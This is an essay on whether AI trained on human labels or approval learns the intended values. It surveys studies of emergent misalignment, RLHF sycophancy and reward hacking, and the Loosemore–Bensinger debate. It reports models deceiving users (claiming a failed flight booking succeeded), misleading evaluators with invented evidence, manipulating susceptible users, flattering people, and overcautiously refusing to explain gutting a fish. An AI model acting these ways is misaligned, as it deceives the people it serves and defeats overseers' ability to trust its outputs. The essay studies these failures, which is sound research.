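The essay's evidence that learners pick the wrong concept is the story of the Army network that detected cloudy days instead of tanks. In Yudkowsky's telling, researchers had 100 photographs of camouflaged tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone. They trained a neural network on half of each set. A network can memorize its training pictures, so they tested it on the other 100, and it classified every one correctly. The Pentagon then tried the network on its own photographs, and the network did no better than chance. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones.

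The researchers in the story sensibly kept back a test set, but it didn't reveal the problem because it came from the same two batches of photographs as the training set. Such a test shows that a program will do well on more pictures like the old ones. It doesn't guarantee that the program will do well on pictures that differ, even if only in the weather.

The story may well be false. Yudkowsky wrote that he had come across several versions but never found an original source, and he called it a parable that "might or might not be fact". The writer Gwern Branwen later collected many versions, which disagree about the country, the number of photographs and what the network had actually detected. He traced the story back to the 1960s, when researchers did try to detect tanks in photographs, but found no record of the failure and concluded that it was probably an urban legend.

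A documented case from medicine supports the argument better. John Zech and colleagues (2018) trained networks to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from several American hospital systems. At one of them, 34 per cent of the X-rays showed pneumonia, and at another about 1 per cent. The networks could tell almost perfectly which hospital an X-ray came from, so they could do rather well by guessing "pneumonia" for the first hospital and "healthy" for the second. In three of five comparisons, they did significantly worse on X-rays from hospitals that had not supplied the training data. The Army's network was said to be useless, but these networks had learned something about pneumonia as well as about hospitals, and the usual test could not separate the two.

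### Cases that left no trace in the data

More varied photographs would have fixed the tank detector. But Yudkowsky also argued that for some cases the data does not contain the right answer in any form. His example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose husband and parents fought in court for years over whether to remove her feeding tube. Suppose a machine had learned to tell the living from the dead using only pictures from ancient Greece. Nobody there kept breathing for years on medical support after losing most of their brain. The people who labelled the pictures would never have had to ask whether life consists in breathing or in the ability to think, so their labels would not depend on the answer, and no method of learning could extract it from them.

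This is right for a learner that has only the pictures. People in 2005 had no labelled examples of such cases either, but they argued about them using older ideas about consent, suffering and what makes someone a person, all of which the Greeks had discussed at length. A learner that had also read Greek philosophy and drama would have much more to go on. Whether that would be enough depends on whether the new judgement follows from values people already held or is one they had to invent, and in the Schiavo case they never agreed.

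Hibbard's recordings of faces and voices would contain plenty of people laughing and crying, but no one deciding whether permanent pleasure from electrical stimulation counts as a good life. The machines that engineers actually built were trained on a large body of writing, which includes discussion of such questions.

### The reply from deep learning

In 2024 a critic argued in a comment under the essay that it relied on counting arguments, which the success of modern networks had shown to be wrong or at least irrelevant. He asked a language model about the molecular smiley face and got the correct answer, that it was not what people wanted. Another reader pointed to Yudkowsky's joke that one might as well make a chess player by running a neural network over winning and losing games. By then, a network trained on records of chess games could play, and Stockfish, one of the strongest chess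 programs, used a network to judge positions.

The joke is dated, because language models have clearly learned the boundaries of many vague human concepts, including ones nobody has written down, and often apply them sensibly to new cases. The language model's answer is weaker evidence of this than it looks, since people have discussed molecular smiley faces online since 2006 and a model trained on the internet has probably read those discussions. An unfamiliar example would be a better test. The answer also doesn't show whether a machine would act on the concept it describes, which is a separate problem.

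The AI researcher Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made the objection to counting more precisely in *Counting Arguments Provide No Evidence for AI Doom* (2024). They were criticizing a different argument, which counts the goals a trained machine might have and concludes that most would lead it to deceive its trainers. They pointed out that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks cannot learn at all, because for any training set, far more functions fit the training data and fail on new data than fit both.

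In a standard machine learning exercise, students train a network on 60,000 images of handwritten digits and test it on 10,000 others. A function chosen at random from all those that fit the training images would get about 10 per cent of the test images right, since there are ten digits. Ordinary networks get more than 99 per cent right.

Counting the concepts that fit the labels therefore doesn't justify treating each as equally likely. Yudkowsky did not quite do that. He used the count to show that the labels don't determine which concept a network learns, so its inductive bias must, and Belrose and Pope would agree. They disagree with him about how far to trust the inductive bias of real networks. The digit results are weaker evidence on this question than they seem, because the test digits came from the same collection as the training digits. The molecular smiley face is of interest because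 it lies outside the training collection.

### Shortcuts and wrong goals

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture*, Robert Geirhos and colleagues (2019) tested networks on pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with the skin of an elephant. When people named either the shape or the texture, they chose the shape about 96 per cent of the time, while a standard network of the period chose it about 22 per cent of the time. The network had learned to recognize cats mostly by their fur, which works on photographs of cats. This is called shortcut learning, in which a network relies on a feature that predicts the labels in training but fails elsewhere.

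Later results are better. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues (2023) trained a much larger network, with 22 billion adjustable numbers, on far more images. It chose the shape 87 per cent of the time, though nobody had programmed it to prefer shape. For this shortcut, more data and larger networks moved the inductive bias most of the way towards the human one, as Hibbard would have hoped. But it is one shortcut among many, and researchers could measure the improvement only because they already knew to look for it.

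In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco and colleagues found a related failure in machines that act. They trained a program to play a simple video game in which a character runs and jumps through a level and gets a reward for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put it somewhere else, the character often ran past it to the end of the level, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. The program had learned the wrong goal, because reaching the coin and reaching the end had earned exactly the same rewards in training.

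The remedy was much the same as for the statue in the table. When the researchers placed the coin at random in even a small share of the training levels, the character missed it much less often. But they had to know that the coin's position was the problem. In Hibbard's plan, the trainers would have to separate happiness from everything that always accompanies it in the recordings, including things that only a sufficiently powerful machine could separate from it. A machine that searches for whatever its classifier scores highest will look for exactly these cases. The trainers might also fail to notice that their labels reward looking happy to a labeller, a problem with any training that relies on human approval.

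### Training on insecure code

Since 2025, experiments on language models have provided a new kind of evidence about how a learner chooses between concepts that fit the same examples. Jan Betley and colleagues took models that had already learned to be helpful and harmless, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, and trained them further on a narrow task, a process called fine-tuning. The data were 6,000 requests for programming help, each followed by code with an undisclosed security flaw. Afterwards the models behaved badly on questions unrelated to code, producing dangerous recommendations and claims that AI should enslave humans. The researchers named this emergent misalignment.

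The model gave bad answers only some of the time. When it was asked what it would do as ruler of the world, roughly half its answers were bad, according to *On Emergent Misalignment*, an early account of the results by Zvi Mowshowitz. Control models trained on secure code stayed well behaved, as did those trained on insecure code that a user had requested for a computer security class. The requested code was also flawed, but providing it helped the user rather than betraying them.

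The examples fitted at least two rules: "write flawed code" and "do harm to the person who asks". The models moved some way towards the second, which is much broader. Before publishing, Betley and colleagues showed other researchers a list of possible results that included the real ones, without saying which were real. The researchers rated the real results as highly surprising, which suggests that even people who build these systems had not predicted which way the inductive bias would go.

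Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found the same effect outside programming. They had GPT-4o write questions about health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science, along with correct and incorrect answers. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on the incorrect answers in any of these fields made it broadly misaligned, while fine-tuning it on the correct ones did not. When asked for quick ways to make money, a model fine-tuned on incorrect answers about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank.

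Wang and colleagues also produced misalignment with rewards alone, which is closer to Hibbard's design. A grading program gave a reasoning model higher scores for wrong answers, and the model again became misaligned outside the field it had trained on. A score carries much less information than a written example, so they inferred that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already contains some representation of it and training only has to find it.

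To look for this representation, they compared GPT-4o's internal activity before and after fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into separate features, in this case about 2.1 million. They took the thousand features that had increased the most and strengthened each one in the original model. Ten of them controlled misalignment particularly well, and the most effective one seemed to represent a "toxic persona". When they strengthened it, the original GPT-4o gave malicious answers, and when they suppressed it, the misaligned models improved. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, did similar work on four open models and searched a million web documents for text that activated the features. They found stories about villains, domination and harmful agents.

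On this account, the fine-tuning works like the short pointer that picks out one part of a large model of people. The network had already learned what a villain is from ordinary text, and a few thousand bad answers then selected that character. This might encourage a defender of Hibbard, because if bad answers can select something as rich as malice, a few thousand good labels might do the same for happiness.

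### How general the effect is

That hope depends on the selected concept still applying far from the training data, and here the evidence is less favourable. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested six models, each fine-tuned on one or more of four harmful datasets, with 822 questions that people had asked chatbots. For each question, they measured how far the model's internal activity before fine-tuning lay from its average for the training examples. The greater the distance, the less malicious the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The correlation averaged −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

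This figure somewhat overstates how well the method works. Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 neighbouring questions before computing the correlation, and they reported the result from the layer of the network where it was strongest. The model's behaviour on any single question must be harder to predict. However, they found the relationship across many layers, and it almost vanished in models without the harmful training, where the correlation averaged −0.07.

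They then rewrote the training data in a different form with the same content. For example, they turned bad medical advice into the output of small computer functions, and insecure code into conversational advice. Misalignment fell by about half on average, in both directions. If the model had simply learned "be evil", the format should have mattered less.

The evidence also counted against the idea that a network has a single direction for evil. Researchers can subtract a model's average internal activity during aligned answers from its average during misaligned ones, and treat the difference as a direction along which the model becomes worse. In one model, the directions from bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (0.77, where 1 means identical), but those from medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). When Li and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction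 from the model trained on medical advice, its rate of misaligned answers rose from about 4 per cent to 15. Removing the medical-advice direction reduced the rate to about 1 per cent. They concluded that no single evil persona explains the effect. Models that they merely told to act evil showed no consistent fading with distance, so fine-tuning must do something at least partly different from making a model play a villain.

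Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that the misalignment was broad but uneven, and could partly predict from the model's activity before fine-tuning where it would appear. Susceptibility also varies between models. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on thirteen datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, flattery and discrimination. They scored each change as a share of the possible deterioration, so a rise in bad behaviour from 20 to 60 per cent counts as 0.5. The models' average scores ranged from 0.001 to 0.565, with no clear relation to model size. The lowest score may be due to that model's unusual design, which the fine-tuning method could only partly reach. The model with the highest score had also lost some of its general ability,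 so part of its score may reflect incompetence rather than misalignment.

They also found that models with the same overall rate of misalignment can misbehave in different ways. Among pairs of fine-tuned models with identical rates on the eight questions that Betley and colleagues used, 68 per cent differed by more than 0.2 on at least one kind of behaviour. One model may mostly deceive people while the other mostly discriminates. This counts against the idea that badness, or goodness, is one thing.

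Training data doesn't have to be malicious to produce misaligned answers. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, fine-tuned models on unusual tastes in art and, separately, on crude toilet preferences. Among the coherent answers, 54 of 918 (5.9 per cent) counted as misaligned in the first case and 47 of 1,039 (4.5 per cent) in the second, compared with 4 per cent in an earlier experiment with insecure code. This may be because odd tastes suggest an odd character, or because any training that pushes a model away from its usual manner slightly weakens its good behaviour. The results are consistent with both explanations.

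The evidence that misalignment is easy to reverse is open to a similar doubt. Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to reverse the misalignment caused by training on insecure code. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports an equally quick recovery, but traces most of it to a difference in the length of the answers. Once the lengths matched, the models could switch repeatedly between good and bad behaviour. Wang and colleagues used different models and data, so their result may still hold, but anyone relying on it should check for the same effect of answer length.

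### Good and bad as one bundle

In February 2025, in posts that Mowshowitz reproduces, Yudkowsky wrote that he would not have predicted the first results, and called them "*possibly*" the best AI news of the year so far. He reasoned that if a model trained to write bad code also turns bad in other ways, then good things have become tangled together inside it as a "central preference vector". A developer who improves one kind of behaviour may therefore improve others, and could make weak systems useful for longer before anything goes badly wrong. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *The Evil Vector*, read the result in much the same way, as the discovery of a single direction between good and evil. Li and colleagues later found that the directions differ with the data, which counts against a literal version of this reading.

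Alex Turner drew the opposite lesson. He had already believed that models generalize good behaviour fairly well, so the news to him was that they could also generalize in a surprising and harmful way. Both reactions are reasonable, since Yudkowsky had expected less coherence in what models learn and Turner had expected more control over it.

Yudkowsky still expected the same eventual outcome. He took it as a sign of immaturity that systems mixed their knowledge of what people approve of with their own preferences, and he compared them to someone who has memorized many routes through a town without forming a map. He expected a smarter system to separate the two. The experiments neither support nor contradict this prediction, which is about machines that do not exist.

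If Anyone Builds It, the website of his book with Soares, gives a reason that bears more directly on Hibbard. Its page *What about the experimental result suggesting good behaviors correlate?* calls the finding a minor positive update, but doubts that the "goodness" inside a language model is real goodness. It may be something that usually accompanies goodness, such as respect for social consensus. The page's example is Llama 2, a 2023 model that refused to explain how to gut a fish on the grounds that this was unethical. Llama 2 had been trained on a great many examples of harmful requests and proper refusals, and the rule "refuse if it sounds violent" fitted most of them. Newer models are less prone to such refusals.

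## What happens when human approval is the reward

### Predicting the labeller

People who label recordings can't observe happiness directly. Suppose Hibbard's trainers label 10,000 recordings and get 500 wrong. In 400 cases they mistake a polite smile for a happy one, and the other 100 are random slips of attention. A classifier that had somehow learned what happiness is would match 9,500 of the labels. One that had learned what looks happy to these trainers would also count the polite smiles as happy, so it would match 9,900 and miss only the random slips. Training strengthens whatever matches the labels, so it favours the classifier that has learned the trainers' mistakes.

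Yudkowsky's defender made this argument in 2022, and *What Values May an AI Learn?*, an online introduction to AI alignment, works through it for an imaginary chatbot. The chatbot has a critic, a component that learns to predict the reward for each possible answer, and the chatbot gives the answers that the critic scores highest. Human raters try to reward honesty, so at first the critic may well learn to favour answers that match what the chatbot believes. But this rule predicts too low a rating when the chatbot says something false and nobody notices, and too high a rating when it truthfully contradicts a rater's mistaken belief. Each error weakens the rule. A critic that favours answers matching what the rater believes will predict the rating correctly in both cases. This second rule is about as simple as honesty, because the chatbot already has to represent the rater's beliefs to predict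 the rater's replies.

The argument is right about which rule predicts the ratings better, but learners don't choose rules by accuracy alone. If happiness is much easier to learn than the trainers' impression of it, a learner's inductive bias may lead it to ignore 400 anomalous labels as noise. *What Values May an AI Learn?* also concedes that its critic is trained from scratch, whereas language models first learn from a great deal of human writing, which probably helps explain why they are mostly nice. Nobody knows how long that influence will last as developers rely more on training by reward.

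### Three ways to raise the score

A machine can earn approval by doing people good, but also in ways that leave them no better off. For example, a machine that looks after an old man at home might be scored by relatives who watch by camera and rate how happy he seems.

The machine could deceive the relatives by keeping him out of the camera's view during his bad hours, which would leave his life unchanged. It could also influence what he says or shows, for example by asking him to smile or by changing the subject whenever he starts to complain. Or it could change him, with a drug or by slowly lowering his expectations until a cup of tea delights him. In that case the relatives would be right that he is pleased. Hibbard conceded a failure of this last kind in 2012.

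More cameras would make it harder for the machine to deceive a person, and a private conversation with a trusted friend might get around its influence on what he says. Neither would help if the machine had changed him, since he would accurately report that he was satisfied and the machine would still get a high score. Hibbard's 2004 revision, which rewarded agreement from humans, has the same problems, because a machine can obtain agreement by deceiving people, influencing what they say, or changing them.

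### Training on human feedback

Developers of language models have used human approval as a reward for years, though no one has built Hibbard's machine. In their method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare two answers to the same question and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score. The developers then train the language model to produce answers that score well. These steps resemble Hibbard's two stages, with the reward model in place of his classifier.

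The usual reward model assumes that the chance of a rater preferring answer A to answer B depends on the difference between their scores, r(A) and r(B):

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If A scores one point more than B, raters should prefer it about 73 per cent of the time, and if it scores two points more, about 88 per cent. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the original language model, since the reward model's scores become less reliable on unusual answers. With that penalty, the ideal result of training is

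new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(β × score),

where β measures the optimization pressure. This is much the same arithmetic as the Outcome Pump's.

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, used this formula to study sycophancy, the tendency of a model to endorse what a user already believes even when it is false. They proved that training increases sycophancy exactly when the average of e^(β × score) is higher for answers that agree with the false belief than for answers that correct it. Only the average scores matter under light pressure, but a few answers with very high scores can determine the result when the pressure is heavy.

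For example, suppose a model agrees with a user's false belief 30 per cent of the time, and that every correction scores 0. Most raters dislike the agreement, so 99 in 100 agreeing answers score −1, but one in 100 is charming enough to score 5. At β = 0.5, training reduces agreement to 24 per cent. At β = 1, agreement rises to 44 per cent, and at β = 2 it reaches 99 per cent. A developer who tested only the lightest training, β = 0.5, would conclude that training reduces flattery.

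Shapira and colleagues point out that the bias comes from the raters and that training only amplifies it. A model that is already confident of its facts hardly ever agrees with a false belief, so training has little to amplify. In their experiments, however, reward models often scored agreement above correction, and this shifted the behaviour of language models in every configuration they considered.

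### More convincing answers that are no more correct

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this kind of training can lead models to deceive people. They used two small language models, one for questions about long passages and one for programming problems. For each task, people judged the model's answers to 250 questions from before and after RLHF, without being told which were which. The 35 evaluators of the reading task had three minutes per answer, and the ten students who judged the programs had ten minutes. Independent answer keys and thorough software tests showed which answers were correct.

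Correctness barely improved, but people approved of more answers and accepted many more of the wrong ones.

| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, human judgements of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general preferences of chatbot users | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

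In the first of these cases, evaluators misjudged 58.5 per cent of the trained model's answers, which is worse than random guessing. The trained reading model invented more believable evidence and argued for wrong answers more consistently. The programming model wrote tangled code that passed the few tests evaluators thought of but failed the thorough ones. Evaluators spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs, so laziness does not explain the result.

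The time limits may explain some of it. Few people can read several thousand words in three minutes, so evaluators on the reading task had to rely heavily on the model's argument. Raters of commercial chatbots are often in a hurry too, but experts with plenty of time would surely have caught more mistakes. The programming reward was also a stand-in for human judgement. Wen and colleagues had noticed that evaluators typically wrote two or three simple tests, so they rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests.

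None of this shows that the models intended to mislead anyone. Wen and colleagues also tried a probe, which checks a model's internal activity for signs of deception. It was almost perfect at detecting a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed code, but did no better than chance on theirs. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) cautions that this shows only that the probe did not transfer to the second model, which may still carry some internal sign of its errors. The paper's own subject, invented references, shows how easily such training can go wrong, because an answer with invented sources can look the same as one with real sources until somebody checks them, which takes a lot of work.

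*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar pattern in the style of a model's answers. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of the model's responses received the top satisfaction rating, an increase of 48 per cent. On a marketplace test set, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and true but misleading statements.

### Ratings from users

Paid raters usually judge a model's conversations with other people, while users who click thumbs up or thumbs down rate answers addressed to themselves. A model that knows something about these users can adapt to their weaknesses.

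In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) took a language model that already had safety training and trained it further on ratings from simulated users, played by other language models. In one setting, the model tried to book a flight with a tool that returned an error the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about the error, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Sometimes it asked whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather, which avoided the complaint without a false claim about the booking. In another setting, users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking. In the simulation, users who tried it enjoyed it and were in a better mood when they rated the chatbot, and the model learned to leave out the dangers. Together, these cases resemble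 all three ways of raising the score, although Williams and colleagues call the set-up in the second setting unrealistic.

In a further experiment, only 2 per cent of the users in a therapy setting were, by design, susceptible, meaning that they gave high ratings to a chatbot that encouraged their bad habits. The model learned to recognize these users from descriptions of their character and encouraged their habits, but gave everyone else sensible advice. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language did not detect the change.

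Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding ordinary safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, hardly reduced the harmful behaviour, though the model's scores on standard tests improved. Using another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but in the booking task the trained model stopped lying and more often talked users out of booking, which was harder to detect.

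Because the users were simulated, the experiment can't show how often real people would reward such behaviour. The researchers wrote the instructions that made some users easy to exploit, so the results show what a model can learn if such people exist. The finding about the 2 per cent is still the most worrying, because it doesn't require exploitable users to be common.

A milder failure occurred with real users in April 2025. OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, on 25 April and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered people, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI first admitted, in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It later explained, in the longer *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up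 and thumbs-down ratings. The company thought this reward had helped weaken its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

This is OpenAI's early assessment. Besides adding ratings, the update changed how the model used memory and recent data, and OpenAI suspected that the changes combined to cause the problem, though each had looked harmless on its own. OpenAI did not publish an experiment that removed only the ratings.

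The tests before release failed as one would expect from the story of the tank detector. A small group of users tried the new model and liked it, but the new reward was already based on much the same evidence. Some expert testers reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update because the users' response was positive.

### Why people reward flattery

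Experiments suggest that people often can't tell when flattery is bad for them, which makes the ratings more harmful. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) described two experiments on how flattering advice affects people in personal conflicts. The version published in *Science* under the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) added a third experiment, and the three had 2,405 participants in total.

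The researchers first tested 11 widely used models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49 per cent more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, using only posts where the forum had judged the poster to be in the wrong. The models sided with the poster 51 per cent of the time. The Decoder gives an example from the study in which someone had hung rubbish on a tree in a park without bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home, while GPT-4o praised the person's intention to clean up.

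In the third experiment, 800 people recalled a real conflict and discussed it in a live chat with either a flattering or a critical model. On a seven-point scale, those who used the flattering model rated themselves about one point more in the right and half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers about 9 per cent higher in quality and were about 13 per cent more likely to say they would return to it. In another experiment, telling people the advice came from an AI made them trust it less but did not reduce its effect on their judgement.

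Two features of the design make the harm harder to measure. Every participant received either endorsement or disapproval, so the critical model may have caused some of the difference by making people more apologetic. The researchers had also asked for fairly ambiguous conflicts in the live chats, so some participants may have been in the right. The evidence that participants preferred flattery is clearer. Cheng and colleagues did not train a model on these ratings, but a developer who did would be rewarding it for advice that made people surer of themselves and less willing to apologize.

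Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for related harms. These were conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, replace their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. The most common severe harm, distorted belief, occurred in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some conversations, the chatbot confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others, it wrote romantic messages that users apparently sent unchanged, and a few of those users regretted it because the words weren't theirs.

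In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for such harm received thumbs up more often than average. Sharma and colleagues also found that a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers sometimes gave higher scores to more harmful ones. Most of this evidence concerns potential rather than actual harm, and people who rate conversations may differ from those who don't. The researchers also acknowledge that some people simply want to defer to others. A person who wants a chatbot to decide for them and is happy with the result is a difficult case for any score based on satisfaction, even an accurate one.

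### Better signals

Training on approval has also done a lot of good. In 2022, Long Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI used the same three steps to produce InstructGPT, a language model that follows instructions. People preferred the answers of a small version to those of GPT-3, a model more than a hundred times its size. That alone is weak evidence, because the training had aimed at people's preferences. But when the answer had to come from a text the user supplied, the trained models invented information in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. Before this kind of training, a language model given a question might well have continued with more questions, and approval was a good enough proxy to correct that.

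Developers can also change the reward signal. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI graded answers for sycophancy and included the grade in the reward. It reported that sycophantic replies in its own tests fell from 14.5 per cent with GPT-4o to less than 6 per cent with GPT-5. Shapira and colleagues derive a more precise correction. It lowers the score of agreeing answers just enough to stop training from making agreement more common, and otherwise changes the model as little as possible.

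Both remedies are specific to flattery, but Wen and colleagues had a more general one. When they rewarded the model for correct answers, it became more accurate and its wrong answers misled people far less often. This is good evidence that the flawed reward caused the trouble, rather than reinforcement learning itself. However, the remedy worked because the researchers had an answer key, and Hibbard's trainers would not have one for happiness.

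These failures are much less extreme than a galaxy filled with smiley faces. The models could only choose words, and in most of the experiments they stayed fairly close to the original model. Under the RLHF formula with β = 1, an answer that the original model gives once in a million times must score almost 14 points more than an ordinary answer to become as likely, and an answer with zero probability stays at zero. Training can also reward only the strategies a model tries, and a chatbot discussing somebody's flight will not try molecular engineering. A superintelligence that searched through its own plans would not have these limits, which is why Yudkowsky expects much worse from it. But he bases this on an argument about search, and the chatbot experiments test only its premise that approval and benefit can diverge under optimization pressure.

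More capable models might not make the problem worse at every step, since they could also help raters find mistakes. But *What Values May an AI Learn?* argues that people cannot safely test a machine able to take over, so they will have to predict its behavior from weaker ones. The evidence from weaker machines is thinnest for the failure that Hibbard conceded, because that failure involves changing people, which takes time. Williams and colleagues tried rewarding their model over conversations of up to ten steps, but the training was too unstable to produce much more harm than training on conversations of one or two steps.

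## Whether a machine that understands human values will pursue them

A machine can know what people value without acting on it. The chatbot that falsely told simulated customers their flights were booked had presumably read in its training text that people hate being lied to about such things. Reporting this knowledge in a form that somebody can use is a separate step between knowing and acting, and it is easy to overlook.

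A machine models human values if it can predict what people would welcome or object to. It reports them if its developers can describe an outcome and get back a reliable judgment of how good it is. Producing a function that gives such judgments is the problem of value specification. The machine acts on human values if its own choices depend on them. People can also do one of these things without the next. A confidence trickster understands what his victim wants but doesn't reveal it, and a restaurant critic may judge food well but eat badly. Hibbard wanted his classifier to report human values, and he relied on hard-wiring to make a second machine act on the reports.

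### Loosemore's contradiction

In 2006, Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky's machine was clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to recognize a face. Richard Loosemore of Wells College turned this complaint into a general argument in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014). The nanny of the title is a machine that is told to maximize human pleasure and puts everybody on a drip of dopamine, a chemical involved in the brain's response to rewards. People would doubt the sanity of anyone who proposed to make humanity happy by rewiring everyone's brain. Loosemore found it odd to call a machine superintelligent if it proposed the same thing.

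Loosemore argued that such a machine would know that many of its concepts are vague, that its probabilities can be wrong, and that it often has to end a search early for lack of time. If its programmers told it that the dopamine drip was clearly a design error and it carried on anyway, it would be treating its conclusions as beyond question while knowing that they are not. Loosemore called this the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". He argued that a machine that ignored such evidence once would have done so throughout its development, and so would never have become superintelligent. He expected a superintelligent machine to notice the contradiction and redesign itself.

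Loosemore also thought a designer could add code to compare the machine's plans with what the programmers say they intended. In 2011, Yudkowsky had called such a check an extremely good idea, but warned that a machine told to maximize its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains until they were satisfied. In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*, a longer version of the argument, Loosemore asked why a machine that must consult people before it acts would rewire them before consulting them. He argued that it would do so only if it ranked efficiency above the check, and that a designer could rank efficiency lower.

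A rule to ask first is a fair answer to the brain-rewiring story, because it is different from a goal of getting the answer "yes". But the machine still needs a definition of asking that excludes putting a misleading question to a tired programmer. The rule therefore depends on some of the same information about human intentions as the goal it protects.

Loosemore blamed designs in which a machine reasons with explicit logical statements and maximizes a number. He preferred systems that choose an action by balancing many weak constraints at once, as he believed brains do. He pointed out that nobody had built a general intelligence of the logical kind, while about seven billion people were examples of the other kind. Language models are closer to his preferred design, since no line of their code states a goal. But he expected such systems to be inherently stable, and the models that turned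 malicious after training on a few thousand examples of bad code do not support that.

### The genie that doesn't care

Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had answered an earlier version of Loosemore's argument in a 2013 essay, "The Genie Knows, but Doesn't Care". In it, a man asks a genie to fulfill his values and ends up in a heap of ashes. He reasons that the genie is a superintelligence, so it cannot have been too stupid to understand him or too weak to help, and that nobody made it hate him. He overlooks the possibility that the genie understood the wish perfectly but had a different goal.

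An early commenter on Loosemore's longer essay restated the point with two imaginary pieces of code. The programmers try to write benevolence as code and produce B001. The machine later works out that they would have preferred B002, but it has no reason to switch because it evaluates everything by B001, including the switch itself. Loosemore answered that the commenter was only repeating the story his essay was meant to refute.

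A machine that doubts its own reasoning doubts whether its plan will achieve its goal, B001. The programmers' protests are not evidence about that, so the machine can agree that they made a mistake and carry on without contradicting itself. Similarly, people can learn that sex evolved because it leads to reproduction and still use contraceptives.

Bensinger's main objection to simply instructing a machine to do what people mean was that programmers have to install the instruction while the machine is still simple, in terms it can already handle. By the time the machine is clever enough to grasp the full meaning, it has a goal of its own and will use its new understanding to pursue that goal. He also doubted that meaning would be an easier subject than ethics, since it might turn out to be thousands of separate problems, and following an instruction well already requires a grasp of the speaker's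 unstated aims. If someone did find code that made a machine care reliably about its programmers' intentions, he argued, that code would itself be the solution to the problem of making AI friendly.

Loosemore later rephrased his case by imagining a machine whose goal includes comparing the results of each action with a description in words of the results people wanted. If they don't match, the machine shuts down its goal code for repair. A critic replied that a machine which behaved like the nanny had never had this goal, and that the difficulty was giving it the goal in the first place. By then the two agreed about how a machine with the right goal would behave, but they meant different things by "goal". For Bensinger's side, a goal includes every detail of the code that ranks outcomes, while for Loosemore it is more like an instruction to an employee, who is expected to find out the details.

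Bensinger's argument about timing is weaker than it was. He pictured programmers who write a goal by hand for a simple machine, which then rapidly improves itself. A language model, by contrast, first learns a great deal about people from text, and only then do developers train it to behave in certain ways, so they can refer to concepts it already has. This doesn't guarantee that the training will work, but Bensinger's title would have been more cautious if it had said that the genie *might* not care.

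### Barnett's argument from GPT-4

GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, gave reasonable answers to most ethical questions and usually did what a user meant even when the request was ambiguous. Later that year the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that people at MIRI should conclude from this that alignment is easier than they had thought.

Barnett's point was that GPT-4 states its value judgments openly, so anyone can check them against their own, whereas a machine that merely understands human values might lie about them or stay silent. He did not accuse the people he was criticizing of expecting a superintelligence to misunderstand people. He thought that a successor to GPT-4 able to process images as well as text could soon serve as an adequate "human value function", where adequate means about as good as an ordinary person. He left open whether such a system would want to maximize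 the function.

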